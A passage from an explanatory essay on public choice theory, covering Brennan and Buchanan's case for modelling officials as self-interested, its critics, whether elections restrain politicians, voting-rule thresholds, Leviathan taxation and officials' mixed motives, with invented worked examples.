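This happens because the loss rises with the square of the deviation. If a company sells D too few crossings, the town loses ½D² dollars, so a company that restricts its sales twice as much does four times the harm. Even a citizen who isn't risk-averse should choose rules as if she were, because a worse-than-average official does more harm than a better-than-average official does good. Brennan and Buchanan called this "quasi-risk aversion".

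This argument depends on harm growing with the square of the misconduct, and not all harm does. A refuse bureau that collects Q units when the right amount is 20 wastes (Q − 20)² dollars. If one bureau in ten maximises its budget and collects 40 units while the rest collect 20, the expected waste is $40, but the average bureau collects 22 units and wastes only $4. Slack costs the public one dollar for each dollar taken. If one bureau in ten takes $400 in slack and the rest take none, the expected loss is $40, which is also what the average bureau takes, so the average gives the right answer. The same is true of a director of works who overpays by $2 million. Some harms, such as those from leaking a secret, come almost entirely with the first small lapse, and for those the average official would look worse than the facts justify.

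Even where the loss does grow with the square of the shortfall, the argument supports only moderate pessimism. If one company in ten exploits, the model that gives the right loss is a company that sells about 13 crossings too few. The average company sells 4 too few and the full monopolist 40. Brennan and Buchanan accurately claimed that the right model is "somewhat closer to the worst-case pole" than the average. They then suggested that something reasonably close to the textbook monopolist might be justified, but this doesn't follow in the one-in-ten case. Treating every company as a full monopolist predicts a loss of $800 when the true loss is $80, so it is wrong by a factor of ten, as is treating every company as average.

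Kornhauser described a more direct method, in which the designer works out what would happen under each motive and weights the results by how likely each motive is. In the ferry example, the expected loss is one-tenth of $800 plus nine-tenths of zero, or $80. This method requires an estimate of how many companies exploit, but so does any single model that predicts the loss correctly.

He also noted that self-interest isn't the worst case. A ferry owner who wanted to hurt the town would run no crossings, and the loss would be $3,200 a day, four times what the greedy owner causes. Someone planning for the worst would plan for the malicious owner. Such people are rare, which is a sensible reason not to plan for them, but anyone who accepts that reason must also consider how common greedy owners are.

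### How selfishness spreads

Thomas Hobbes wrote in 1642 that even if the wicked were fewer than the righteous, people would have to guard against everyone because they could not tell the two apart. Brennan and Buchanan turned this into an argument that a few selfish people can make everyone else behave selfishly.

Suppose two department heads each submit either an honest budget request or a padded one. If both are honest, each department gets what it needs. If both pad, the treasury cuts everything crudely and both do worse. If only one pads, the honest department bears all the cuts. The figures below, in millions of dollars, are invented. They follow the pattern Brennan and Buchanan described, in which a person gains only $1 by acting selfishly when their partner cooperates, but $20 when their partner is selfish.

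| | The other head is honest | The other head pads |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest request** | 30 each | 0 for her, 31 for the other |
| **Padded request** | 31 for her, 0 for the other | 20 each |

A head who cares only about her own department will pad her request whatever the other head does. Now suppose she is mildly generous and values each dollar that reaches the other department at ten cents. If the other head is honest, honesty is worth 33 to her and padding 31, so she prefers to be honest. If the other head pads, honesty is worth about 3 and padding 22, so she prefers to pad. With these figures, she will submit an honest request only if she is a little over 90 per cent sure that the other head will do the same, which is close to the threshold that Brennan and Buchanan gave. If one head in five is selfish, the other four will therefore pad too, although they would have preferred not to.

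A larger group is more likely to include a dishonest head. If 95 per cent of heads are honest, the chance that ten chosen at random are all honest is only about 60 per cent. And when the others see one head doing well by padding, they may start to pad out of a sense of fairness.

The result depends on how generous people are. If the department head values each dollar for the other department at fifty cents instead of ten, she needs to be only about 51 per cent sure. Kornhauser added that in some simple models cooperative behaviour survives among self-interested people or even drives self-interest out. He also complained that Brennan and Buchanan never specified how selfishness is supposed to win. That seems unfair to the budget example, where the mechanism is clearly that honest people protect themselves. But he was right that the outcome depends on the details, and a general claim that bad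 behaviour drives out good needs more support than one well-chosen set of payoffs.

Of the five arguments this is the one most friendly to honest officials. A rule that punishes padding matters less because it stops the selfish head than because it lets everyone else trust the others and be honest too. (Critics reply that rules of this kind can also weaken the motives they are meant to protect, the effect that economists call crowding out.)

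### Who wants the job

The last argument is about who ends up in office. If a town auctioned its ferry monopoly, a company that meant to exploit it fully would bid up to its expected profit of $1,600 a day. A company that meant to charge only enough to cover its costs would make no profit, so it could bid nothing. Brennan and Buchanan thought political office works similarly, because the people who most want power over others will fight hardest for it.

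This would make the averages even more misleading. If one potential ferry owner in ten is an exploiter and ten owners bid, there is about a 65 per cent chance that at least one bidder is an exploiter, in which case an exploiter will win. The town's expected loss then rises from $80 to about $520.

However, towns do not sell offices to the highest bidder. Voters and appointment boards try to pick people they trust, though they may not be good at it. Kornhauser thought that how a government recruits matters a great deal, since a patronage system will produce very different administrators from a civil service. He worried that assuming officials are self-interested might even be self-fulfilling, if jobs designed for knaves attract them. Determining whether self-interested people do crowd into politics requires evidence on candidates, which the auction comparison doesn't provide.

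Brennan and Buchanan also said that the projects of those who seek power may be "moral or otherwise". Somebody who wants office to ban alcohol is not greedy, but her aims may still conflict with those of most citizens. So the argument, if it succeeds, gives more support to the claim that officials' interests differ from the public's than to *Homo economicus*.

### When a rule costs more than it saves

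In *Modeling the individual for constitutional choice*, Kogelmann (2015) rejected all the existing defences of the *Homo economicus* model, including symmetry and the argument from increasing costs. He concluded that economists in this tradition are not justified in using the model until someone finds a new argument for it. Kornhauser reached a similar verdict, and reported that Brennan had abandoned the position he once shared with Buchanan. *Constitutional Design and Politics-as-Exchange*, a chapter in a volume on Buchanan, however, offers another methodological defence of the model and calls public choice optimistic because it looks for reforms that would benefit all citizens.

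The critics seem right that none of the five arguments shows that a rule designer should treat every official as self-interested. But a city can drop that assumption and keep many of the rules, because a designer who weights each motive by its likelihood will still want protection against the selfish minority whenever that protection does more good than harm.

Brennan and Buchanan accepted that writing rules as if officials were self-interested has a drawback. They discussed a proposal from the early 1980s to add a balanced budget requirement to the US Constitution. Such a rule would stop politicians from running deficits to win votes, but it might also stop far-sighted politicians from steadying the economy.

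The trade-off is easy to write down. Let *s* be the share of officials who would abuse their discretion, H the harm each of them would do, and *e* the fraction of that harm the rule prevents. Let G be the average loss from tying the hands of an honest official, and C the cost of running the rule. The rule costs more than it saves when

(1 − *s*)G + C > *s* × *e* × H

Suppose the city considers requiring its director of works to always accept the lowest bid. Without the rule, a corrupt director would overpay by $2 million per contract. An honest one would sometimes know that a more expensive firm was the better choice. If that happens in one contract in five, and the better firm would have been worth $1 million more after accounting for its price, the rule costs an average of $200,000 per contract when the director is honest. Administering it costs another $50,000.

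If one director in ten is corrupt and the rule stops all the overpayment, it saves $200,000 per contract but costs $230,000, so the city would be better off without it. The rule saves more than it costs once slightly more than 11 per cent of directors are corrupt. If corrupt directors can get round the rule half the time, for instance by writing specifications that only their favoured firm can meet, the share must be above 21 per cent.

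A waiting period looks much better on the same test. Suppose it prevents half the overpayment, costs $10,000 per contract to enforce and hardly affects honest directors. It then saves more than it costs once about one director in a hundred is corrupt. The choice between these rules depends more on how much each one hinders honest work than on how cynical the council is. The debate about *Homo economicus* tends to leave out this effect on honest work.

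Legal scholars have had the same argument about constitutions. In *Optimizing Constitutionalism*, a chapter of *The Constitution of Risk*, Vermeule argues that constitution-makers should weigh the risks on both sides and not systematically favor caution. He finds this view in *Federalist* 41, where James Madison argued that any power to do good includes discretion that somebody may abuse. On Vermeule's reading, the best amount of political abuse is greater than zero, because eliminating it would sacrifice too much of what government is for.

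Vermeule's main example is the dispute over standing armies. Opponents of the draft US Constitution wanted to ban armies in peacetime, fearing that rulers would use them against the people. Hamilton replied that a ban would leave the country open to invasion, and that an invader could destroy liberty as thoroughly as a domestic tyrant. He also thought that governments would break the ban whenever they felt threatened, since Pennsylvania and Massachusetts had both needed to raise forces against insurrections. In the terms above, he was claiming that G is very large and *e* is close to zero. The Constitution did not include a strict ban, and Vermeule observes that standing armies did not become a regular feature of federal government until after the Civil War. A ban may therefore have been unnecessary, at least for the first seventy years.

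One argument for a cautious constitution is that the officials who apply it are likely to underrate the danger of their own power. Vermeule responded that people misjudge risks in every direction, so a rule that corrects for one bias may worsen another. He is right in principle, but the biases need not be equally strong. It seems plausible that officials more often underestimate the danger of trusting officials than the danger of restraining them, because the power in question is their own. Turley (2015), reviewing Vermeule's book, was also not persuaded that constitutions should give up precautionary rules.

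### Who writes the rules and who guards them

This argument assumes that someone will write good rules and enforce them. Farrant and Paganelli argued that this assumption reintroduces the public-spirited officials Buchanan had claimed to do without.

Buchanan liked to compare constitutional rules to physical barriers. He once asked the economist Richard Musgrave, who had much more faith in government, whether he would put a muzzle on a pet tiger in case it bit someone. By Buchanan's account, Musgrave said he would not, because he might want the tiger to eat the grass. Brennan and Buchanan also used the examples of railings along a cliff and a fence for a dog. Farrant and Paganelli replied that a constitutional limit, unlike a muzzle, works only if people enforce it, and those people have motives of their own. Gordon Tullock had made the same point in 1987, writing that something must enforce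 the rules and "whatever enforces them is itself unbounded".

It is just as hard to explain who would write the rules, since self-interested people would not volunteer to restrain themselves. Brennan and Buchanan partly answered this by arguing that people who don't know what position they will hold in future have a selfish reason to choose rules that protect everyone. But Kornhauser pointed out that real drafters know their positions quite well. At the American constitutional convention, the small states and the slave states both wanted, and got, one house of the legislature in which seats did not depend on population.

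Uncertainty about who will hold power might work better where a rule will last a long time, because a party in power today may be out of power in ten years. Even then, somebody has to enforce the rule when it becomes inconvenient. Everyone benefits from enforcement, but the burden falls on whoever does the enforcing, so self-interested people will tend to leave it to others. Buchanan eventually hoped that citizens would adopt a "constitutional attitude", which depends on their character. Dold and Petersen (2021), in *Stability of the liberal order, moral learning, and constitutional choice*, call this an unresolved tension in his work, since he recognised that choosing a constitution requires morally motivated people.

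The guardians may also fail without being selfish. Vermeule gives the example of a rule that a US president may act in an emergency only with clear authority from Congress. Judges must apply it during a crisis, when they know less than the president about the danger and have good reason to fear the consequences of stopping him. They have therefore tended to read unclear statutes as giving clear authority.

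According to Farrant and Paganelli, Hume avoided the problem because he relied on knaves at every level. The British constitution he admired had no designer and grew out of centuries of bargaining and conflict between rival groups, each of which stopped the others from taking everything. His main example was the House of Commons, which controlled taxation and could have used that control to strip the Crown of its remaining powers. He thought it refrained because many of its members wanted the well-paid offices that the Crown could give them. Since the members' greed restrained the House, Hume concluded that some degree of what his contemporaries called corruption was necessary to keep the constitution in balance.

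Hume's text doesn't quite support the claim that he relied on knaves alone. He wrote that the Crown could command the House "when assisted by the honest and disinterested part" of it. If 200 of 500 members are after Crown offices, the Crown still needs 51 others to vote with it for better reasons. Hume seems to have thought that a constitution can manage with a minority of honest people as long as everyone else's interests lead them to act usefully. That is more believable than a system made entirely of knaves, but less reassuring, because it leaves open how many honest people are enough.

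His approach is also of limited help to people writing rules now. A new state can't wait several centuries for its factions to gradually restrain one another, but it can follow his advice to look at each public body, identify its separate interest, and arrange matters so that pursuing that interest also serves the public. Madison similarly proposed in *Federalist* 51 to tie officeholders' ambitions to the powers of their offices so that they would resist one another.

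For a city contract, this means giving oversight to people who benefit from doing it well. Requiring a second official to sign the bridge contract adds little protection if that official also hopes for a job with the contractor. Letting the losing bidder see the scores and challenge the award adds more, because the firm that bid $10 million has a strong reason to find out why the city paid $12 million, even if it does not care about taxpayers. Someone must still decide the challenge fairly, and losing firms will sometimes bring bad challenges to delay a rival, which must be weighed against what the rule saves.

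## Whether elections are restraint enough

Economists who agree that politicians are self-interested still disagree about whether anything beyond elections has to restrain them. A self-interested baker makes good bread because her customers can go elsewhere, and a self-interested politician might make good laws for the same reason. If that is right, a democracy has little need for most of the constitutional rules Buchanan wanted to add.

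### Wittman's defence of elections

Wittman (1989), in *Why Democracies Produce Efficient Results*, argued that "democratic markets work as well as economic markets". He accepted that politicians want office for their own ends, but said other economists had exaggerated how little voters know and how easily politicians escape voters' control.

The tariff described earlier costs 100 million households $3 a year each and brings ten producers $200 million between them. The households won't organise against it, but the opposition party may do it for them, since it wants office as badly as the government does and needs something to campaign on. *Was Your High-School Civics Teacher Right After All?* (Boudreaux, 1996) quotes a passage from Wittman's later book in which he granted that unorganised voters will not fly to Washington to lobby. He thought legislators would still fear them, because the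 same people can vote against anyone who backs a harmful bill. A retiring legislator has no more elections to lose, but her party does, and it can discipline her to protect its reputation, just as a restaurant chain inspects a motorway branch whose customers never come back.

Competition should also affect how politicians hand out favours. A party that wanted the producers' support could pay them the $200 million out of taxes instead, which would cost each household $2 rather than $3 and leave the producers no worse off. A party that overlooked this would lose votes to its rival. So if elections work as well as Wittman thought, politicians should rarely use tariffs for favours. Yet Boudreaux reported that American consumers were paying two to three times the world price for sugar because of government policy.

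The Chicago economist George Stigler defended the sugar programme in a 1990 lecture that Boudreaux attended. He argued that sugar farmers are a powerful lobby, and that consumers would have bought them off if doing so had been worth the cost. A policy that has lasted for years has therefore, in his view, met the test of time. But by this standard any policy that lasts is efficient, so no lasting policy could count as evidence against the theory. A reviewer in Mises Daily complained that Wittman's standard of efficiency was also unclear, and noted that his 1995 book claimed only that both kinds of market "work well", not that they work equally well.

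Boudreaux accepted half of Wittman's argument. He agreed that elected officials gain nothing from waste, and thought that government carries out its tasks about as cheaply as private firms do, but he denied that the tasks must be worth doing.

### What voters know, and what a vote can tell politicians

Individual voters have little reason to study policy, but elections may work even if most of them don't. Suppose 90 of 100 voters know nothing about two candidates and pick at random. They will split roughly 45 to 45, and if the other ten know which candidate is better and vote for her, she will win about five times in six. This depends on mistakes being equally likely to favor either candidate. If a false belief leads 52 of the 90 to vote for the worse candidate, he wins 52 to 48, even if the other 38 join the ten informed voters in opposing him.

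Caplan (2005), in *From Friedman to Wittman*, argued that voters' errors lean one way, especially about economics. He cited a survey in which Americans thought, on average, that foreign aid took 10 per cent of the federal budget, when the true figure was 1 per cent. Wittman (2005), in *Reply to Caplan*, answered that nobody can guess less than zero, so a few wild guesses will pull up the average. (If nine people say 1 per cent and a tenth says 91, the average is 10.) He also suspected that most people who guess too high would oppose foreign aid even if they knew the truth, in which case their mistake doesn't affect their position. A researcher could check the first reply by looking at the median guess, and the second by telling people the true figure and asking again whether they oppose aid, but Wittman had no results for either.

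Wittman's more general reply was that economists hold voters to a standard they don't apply to shoppers. People spend large sums on worthless cures, but economists don't conclude that markets fail. They check whether shoppers buy less of something when its price rises, so they should check whether voters support a policy less when its cost rises. This applies behavioural symmetry to voters, and the comparison seems fair. But Wittman admitted that the test cannot distinguish ordinary rational voters from the ones Caplan described, who indulge false beliefs because doing so costs them almost nothing. The two cases also differ in that a shopper bears the full cost of a useless remedy, while a voter shares the cost of a useless policy with the whole country.

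Boudreaux's main objection would hold even if voters were fully informed. In six years an American can cast at most two votes for president, four for a representative and three for senators, and thousands of issues depend on those nine votes. He compared an election to a supermarket where shoppers must choose between a few carts that someone else has already filled. The winning candidate cannot tell which policies voters wanted and which they merely put up with.

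The table shows an extreme case of this. Five voters care equally about three issues, and each votes for the party she agrees with on more of them.

| | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | Votes for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Voter 1** | Blue | Red | Red | Red |
| **Voter 2** | Red | Blue | Red | Red |
| **Voter 3** | Red | Red | Blue | Red |
| **Voter 4** | Blue | Blue | Blue | Blue |
| **Voter 5** | Blue | Blue | Blue | Blue |
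| **Majority** | Blue | Blue | Blue | Red |

Red wins the election, although most voters prefer Blue's position on every issue. Political scientists call this the Ostrogorski paradox.

Bundling does not protect every bad policy, though. If a government combines a popular schools policy with the tariff, its rival can copy the schools policy and drop the tariff. Boudreaux's objection is therefore stronger when voters are also too inattentive to notice a $3 saving, or when the producers will fund the rival's campaign if it keeps quiet about the tariff. It is also stronger for issues like abortion, where a party cannot convincingly adopt its opponent's view.

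Switzerland offers some evidence, because citizens' rights to vote on single issues vary from place to place. Feld and Kirchgässner (2000), in *Direct democracy political culture*, found lower public spending and debt where citizens have such rights. Representatives may spend more than voters would approve if asked directly, or thrifty communities may have been keener on referendums in the first place.

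### Why Buchanan wanted more than elections

Buchanan's 1979 article "Politics without Romance" called it a fallacy to presume that "electoral requirements were in themselves sufficient to hold government's Leviathan-like proclivities in check" (reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2022). Leviathan is a biblical sea monster, and Hobbes used its name for the sovereign state.

Buchanan also thought that people who considered elections restraint enough were inconsistent. A majority in power could vote to abolish elections, and nearly everyone wants the constitution to forbid that. In another passage, reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Bonus Quotation of the Day* (2017), he pointed out that anyone who wants guaranteed elections already accepts some constitutional limits on majorities. This is true, but it doesn't show which other limits are needed. Someone can consistently want the constitution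 to protect elections, because they let voters correct later mistakes, and still want the winners to decide taxes.

Buchanan (1975) gives his reason for wanting limits on spending more clearly in *The Threat of Leviathan*, a chapter of his book *The Limits of Liberty*. In his example, three people vote on three projects, each of which costs $99 and is funded by a $33 tax on everyone. The first brings $35 each to A and B, the second $35 each to A and C, and the third $35 each to B and C. Each project passes by two votes to one because two people each gain $2 from it. By the end, everyone has paid $99 and received $70, even though no official has misbehaved and no voter has misjudged any of the projects.

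Buchanan conceded that the three could avoid this result by voting on the budget as a whole, since all of them would prefer no projects to three. Here the bundling that Boudreaux complained about protects the voters, but it doesn't produce a stable result. A party that offers only the first project beats a party that offers nothing, because A and B each gain $2. A party that offers the first and third then wins with the votes of B and C, and a party that offers all three beats it with the votes of A and C. Everyone then prefers nothing again. This is another voting cycle, so the budget depends on who controls the order of votes.

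Buchanan expected politicians to make the problem worse. He described some who want to do good through government, some who enjoy having people seek their help, and some who take bribes. All three kinds gain from new spending programmes, which they can direct at particular groups, but gain little from a general tax cut. He also noted that government employees voted at higher rates than other people. As evidence he cited a fortyfold real increase in United States government spending between 1900 and 1970, to a third of national product. The growth alone doesn't show that elections failed, because a larger and richer population that had lived through a depression and two world wars may have wanted more pensions, schools and soldiers.

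### How large a majority to require

Buchanan and Tullock had earlier asked how many people should have to agree before a government acts. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their 1962 book, they imagined someone who must choose a voting rule without knowing which future votes he will win.

If any one person could act for the whole group, everyone would suffer constantly from other people's decisions. Each resident, for example, could order repairs to her own street at everyone's expense. As the share of votes required rises, fewer decisions go against any given person, and if everyone must agree, none do. But agreement takes time and effort. When a proposal needs only some of the votes, its supporters can replace anyone who asks too much. They can't do this when they need nearly every vote, so each voter can hold out for most of the gain. Buchanan and Tullock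 thought that in large groups the cost of bargaining might then approach infinity, if it included the value of agreements never reached. In the chapter *The Costs of Decision-Making*, they called this cost the only rational economic justification for accepting less than unanimity.

The best rule is the one that makes the harm from adverse decisions and the cost of deciding as small as possible when added together. The following numbers are only an illustration. Let *k* be the required share, let the expected harm be 100(1 − *k*)², and let the decision cost be 50*k*². Raising *k* slightly reduces the harm at a rate of 200(1 − *k*) and raises the decision cost at a rate of 100*k*. The total is lowest where these are equal:

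200(1 − *k*) = 100*k*, so *k* = 2/3

| Required share | Harm | Decision cost | Total | Total if the harm doubles | Total if the decision cost halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 25.0 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 62.5 | 31.3 |
| Two thirds | 11.1 | 22.2 | **33.3** | 44.4 | 22.2 |
| Four fifths | 4.0 | 32.0 | 36.0 | **40.0** | **20.0** |
| Everyone | 0.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 25.0 |

If the harm doubles, the best rule rises to four fifths. It rises by the same amount if the decision cost halves, because only the ratio between the two matters. The formula is more favorable to unanimity than Buchanan and Tullock were, because 50*k*² does not rise sharply as *k* approaches one.

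They concluded that a constitution should contain several voting rules, with near-unanimity for decisions that change people's property rights, which can do great harm, and a lower threshold for ordinary public services. They saw nothing special about a simple majority, and thought 51 per cent hardly better than 49. Anyone who disagreed, they wrote, should show that one of the two costs changes sharply at the halfway point. One plausibly does, because if 49 per cent is enough to pass a law, two opposed groups can each pass their own and repeal the other's. This cannot happen above one half, and in that range they seem right that no particular figure stands out.

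The voting rule also affects how much government people want. Suppose leaving an activity in private hands would cost our chooser 35. He would hand it to a government that needs a two-thirds majority, where the total cost is 33.3, but not to one that decides by simple majority, where it is 37.5. In this example he would accept any rule between about 56 and 77 per cent. So a person who distrusts majorities may accept more government under a stricter rule, as Wicksell had noticed in the 1890s.

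### Limits on taxes, and governments that compete

Requiring a larger majority makes spending harder to approve but does not cap it. Buchanan also argued for a cap on total revenue or spending, because the cost of raising money depends on the whole budget. In his example, a project brings benefits of $103 and costs $90, plus $10 to collect the tax. Adding a second, identical project raises the collection cost to $12 for each, so each costs $102. The second project's benefits still exceed its cost, but the two together yield a surplus of only $2, compared with $3 for one alone. A legislature that considers projects one at a time will miss this. He compared a spending limit to a diet, which people adopt because each extra helping seems worthwhile at the table.

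Buchanan later went further with Brennan and modelled government as a Leviathan that collects as much revenue as it can. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a region's taxable income is 1,000(1 − *t*) million dollars at a tax rate of *t*, because people earn less or hide more as the rate rises. Suppose also that residents want the government to spend $160 million, which a rate of 20 per cent would raise. Leviathan chooses 50 per cent instead, because that raises $250 million, the most it can get.

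One obvious protection is to cap the rate at 20 per cent. Another is to exempt some income from tax. If the constitution exempts a third of all income, and nobody can move income into the exempt part, Leviathan can raise at most $167 million. Economists usually recommend taxing as broad a base as possible, because the rate can then be lower. Brennan and Buchanan saw that this advice assumes a government that will stop when it has enough. The drawback of the exemption is that an honest government would have to charge 40 per cent to raise the same $160 million.

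They also proposed competition between governments. Joulfaian and Marlow (1990) explain in *Government Size and Decentralization* that the idea comes from the theory of monopoly: if people and firms can move to another jurisdiction, no government can tax them as heavily. If taxable income in the example falls to 1,000(1 − 1.5*t*), the most that Leviathan can raise is $167 million, close to what the residents want. But if people are even more mobile and taxable income falls to 1,000(1 − 2*t*), no rate will raise more than $125 million, and even an honest government could not pay for everything the residents want.

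### Whether decentralisation and fiscal rules work

If competition restrains Leviathan, governments should be smaller where local authorities do more of the taxing and spending. In *Searching for Leviathan*, Oates (1985) tested this across American states and then across countries, using three measures of centralisation. Baskaran reports that Oates found no robust or significant relationship between decentralisation and the size of the public sector.

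This counts against a large effect, but it does not refute the theory. Citizens may trust a government close to them with more tasks, and small governments may pay more for each service because they cannot spread their costs as widely. Either could hide the influence of competition. Many tests also count spending by local governments regardless of who raised the money, even though a town funded by grants from the central government has no need to attract taxpayers.

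Later results are mixed. Swiss cantons are a better test because they set many of their own taxes. Feld, Kirchgässner and Schaltegger found in *Decentralized Taxation and the Size of Government* that tax competition in Switzerland was associated with smaller government, while splitting a canton into more municipalities made little difference. Researchers have also found support for the Leviathan model in China, where voters do not choose the government. This is roughly what one would expect if competition between jurisdictions matters most when elections do not restrain officials.

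In 1999 Italy limited the deficits of its municipalities, and in 2001 it relaxed the limit for those with fewer than 5,000 inhabitants. *Do Fiscal Rules Matter?* (Grembi, Nannicini and Troiano, 2016) compared towns just above and just below that size, before and after the change. The towns with the relaxed limit ran larger deficits and charged lower taxes. The effect was stronger where the mayor could run for re-election, so the prospect of an election seems to have encouraged borrowing there.

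Unlike an Italian town bound by national rules, a national parliament can often change the rules that bind it. Germany wrote a strict limit on federal borrowing into its constitution in 2009. In March 2025, after an election but before the new parliament met, the outgoing parliament used a two-thirds vote to exempt defence spending above 1 per cent of GDP from the limit and to allow a €500 billion infrastructure fund. In the new parliament, parties outside the agreement would have had enough seats to block it. The episode supports the doubts in the Independent Institute's *Politics without Romance?*, which calls Buchanan's belief that constitutional politics would prove more durable than ordinary politics wishful thinking. However, the parties that planned to govern needed the Greens' votes to reach two thirds, so the rule still made them bargain with their opponents, as such a rule is meant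 to do.

### Who gains from a veto

Qualified majorities (any threshold higher than a simple majority) make it harder to pass laws, including laws that would end an existing privilege. In an assembly of 100, a lobby needs 51 votes to obtain a tariff by simple majority and 50 to block its repeal. If every change requires two thirds, the lobby needs 67 votes to obtain the tariff but only 34 to keep it. The rule therefore benefits producers who obtained their tariffs before it was adopted.

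The same problem arises with harm that no law created. Buchanan and Tullock said that a person is completely safe from others only if every decision, "public and private", needs his consent. Real constitutions require large majorities for legislation but not for private decisions. A factory owner can therefore start polluting without anyone's consent, and his neighbours then need two thirds of the assembly to stop him.

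In the model, the loss from useful laws that never pass is part of the decision cost. If counting it properly doubles that cost, from 50*k*² to 100*k*², the best voting rule in the example falls from two thirds to a simple majority. So someone who mostly fears what a majority will do should want a stricter rule than someone who mostly fears what a minority will block, even if both think equally badly of politicians.

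Wicksell's approach suggests paying the losers. The households could offer the producers $250 million a year to give up the tariff, and both sides would be better off. But the households would be paying to end something that had only ever harmed them, and other firms would learn that a privilege is worth obtaining for the buyout alone. It may be better to make privileges expire. If the tariff lapses after ten years unless two thirds vote to renew it, the lobby needs 67 votes every time. This would not stop the factory's smoke, which can continue without any law being renewed.

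Buchanan and Tullock accepted that their reasoning has little relevance where class, race or religion divides the population into permanent camps and one camp already holds the advantage. Its members know which side they will be on in future votes. If they own most of the land, they have every reason to require near-unanimity for any change in property rights before they extend the vote to anyone else.

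## The case that officials have mixed motives

Wittman and Buchanan disagreed about elections, but both assumed that politicians want office for their own ends. Richard Musgrave, who helped to found modern public finance, did not share this assumption. He and Buchanan spent a week debating the role of government at the University of Munich, and published the debate in 1999 as *Public Finance and Public Choice*. Musgrave would not suppose, as Hume did, that every man is a knave, and Farrant and Paganelli quote him as preferring to "draw on people's capacity to serve as responsible members of the community".

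Farrant and Paganelli conclude that Musgrave treats officials as more or less angels who need no constitutional checks. His own words are more moderate. In 1997 he wrote that public choice had made important contributions but relied too much on the image of Leviathan, and that bureaucrats "may be public-spirited as well as selfish". This view is much easier to believe than a claim about angels, but it predicts less, because someone must first specify which officials will act for the public, or when.

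### Where public spirit might come from

Some people may enter government to serve the public. In 1990 James Perry and Lois Wise, two scholars of public administration, developed this idea as public service motivation, a wish to serve that pay, power and career do not explain. According to *Creating a Motivated* (2019), from the University of North Carolina's School of Government, they distinguished rational, norm-based and affective motives. A woman who joins a city's works department may find it exciting to help make policy (rational), feel that she owes the city her service (norm-based), and care about a neighbourhood that loses its only route to the hospital whenever the bridge closes (affective). Her excitement fits *Homo economicus* quite well and resembles what Dunleavy thought senior officials wanted, but her sense of duty and her concern for the neighbourhood do not fit *Homo economicus*.

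Behavioural symmetry can fail because people choose their jobs, if those who care about serving the public seek out government work. Suppose a third of all workers care strongly about serving the public and are twice as likely as everyone else to apply for government posts. Half of the applicants will then care strongly. Brennan and Buchanan expected the opposite, that political office would disproportionately attract people who want power. Both could happen at once, since the people who want to be ministers need not resemble the people who want to be food inspectors. Government work may also teach people to care, so a difference between civil servants and bank clerks would not by itself show that more dutiful people had applied to the civil service.

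Steven Kelman argued that public spirit, as well as self-interest, explains a good deal of policy. *Self-interest, Public Spirit and Public Policy* (Spicer, 1988) reviewed his book *Making Public Policy: A Hopeful View of American Government*. The deregulation of American airlines in 1978 fits Kelman's argument. Congress ended controls on fares and routes that most of the airlines wanted to keep, although few passengers had campaigned against them.

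The American Prospect (1994) made a similar case from the 1993 deficit-reduction deal. The magazine attacked as cynical a proposal to give members of Congress modest pork-barrel spending for their districts in the hope that they would then occasionally serve the broader public interest. Congress had just cut the deficit at some risk to its members' seats, even though the benefits of doing so are diffuse. However, the deal passed the House by only 218 votes to 216, and many who voted for it were supporting a president of their own party, so it shows at most that just enough members were willing to take the risk.

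In 1990 the political scientist Jane Mansbridge collected work on mixed motives in *Beyond Self-Interest*. Its contributors wanted social scientists to take duty, love and malevolence seriously as motives. Some suggested ways to model public spirit and self-interest as separate motives within one person.

The bridge contract shows how such a model could be tested. Suppose the director of works values each dollar the residents save at ten cents of her own. Choosing the cheaper firm saves them $2 million, which is worth $200,000 to her, so she will refuse a retirement job worth $150,000 and accept one worth $250,000. If the gap between the bids shrinks to $1 million, she will accept the $150,000 job as well. The size of the gap would matter to a purely selfish director only because a larger one might make her easier to catch. A researcher who could allow for that risk could therefore tell the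 two directors apart.

### The charge of emptiness

Defenders of public choice can answer each of these examples by saying that the officials did what they wanted. The philosopher Tibor Machan (1987), in *Public Choice Theory*, objected that economic analysis is crucial but not sufficient for understanding behaviour. He quoted Milton Friedman, who defined private interest so broadly that even the great saints served theirs.

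In *Rational Fools*, the economist Amartya Sen (1977) attacked this definition by separating sympathy from commitment. If hearing about torture makes you sick and you try to stop it, you are acting from sympathy, and stopping it makes you better off. If hearing about it does not make you feel worse off, but you think torture is wrong and are ready to do something about it, you are acting from commitment. Sen wrote that commitment "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare" (quoted in *Amartya Sen's commitments*, 2012).

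Suppose the director dislikes the owner of the cheaper firm, expects no thanks, and would feel no guilt about taking the job. She chooses the cheaper firm anyway because she thinks she ought to. An economist can still write a function that ranks her options in the order she chose them, but the function no longer measures how well off she is, so it would be odd to offer it as evidence that she serves herself.

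In *Pathologies of Rational Choice Theory* (1994), the political scientists Donald Green and Ian Shapiro criticized the general use of such models in social science, of which public choice is a large part. A theorist who says that officials want money, power and re-election is often wrong, while nothing officials do could refute a theorist who says that they want whatever they want. Green and Shapiro accused researchers of ignoring awkward facts or altering their arguments afterwards to deal with them. Johnson (1996), who quotes the accusation, found "a kernel of truth" in their charges.

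In *Self-Interest and Public Interest*, a defense of public choice, Munger (2011) cites a large body of research finding that American legislators vote according to their own ideology instead of their voters' wishes. He counts this as self-interest because the legislators are doing as they please, but a critic would count the same votes as evidence of conviction. If acting on an ideology is self-interested, then so is giving up a seat in Congress to help strangers, and the claim that officials pursue their own interests no longer rules out any behavior.

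Buchanan defended public choice more carefully, as a research programme in the sense of the philosopher Imre Lakatos. Members of such a programme do not test its hard core of presuppositions, but they do test the more specific theories they build on it, such as Niskanen's model of a bureau. This is a respectable way to do science, but Lakatos also thought that a programme was degenerating if its members only ever adjusted it to fit facts that other people had found. Green and Shapiro were alleging something close to this.

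### Why people vote

Voting is the standard test case. Political scientists often describe a voter as someone who goes to the polls if

*p* × B + D > C

where *p* is the chance that her vote decides the election, B is what she gains if the better candidate wins, C is the cost of voting, and D is whatever she gets from the act of voting itself. On the figures given earlier, *p* is 1 in 17,000 and B is $1,000, so *p* × B is six cents. If voting takes half an hour and she values her time at $10 an hour, C is $5. Without D, she should stay at home.

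Some people would still vote, because if nobody else did, one person could choose the president. The chance of casting the deciding vote falls roughly with the square root of the number of voters, and it has to be at least 1 in 200 to make a $5 trip worthwhile. It drops to that level when about 15,000 people vote in the entire country. More than 150 million people voted in the American presidential election of 2020.

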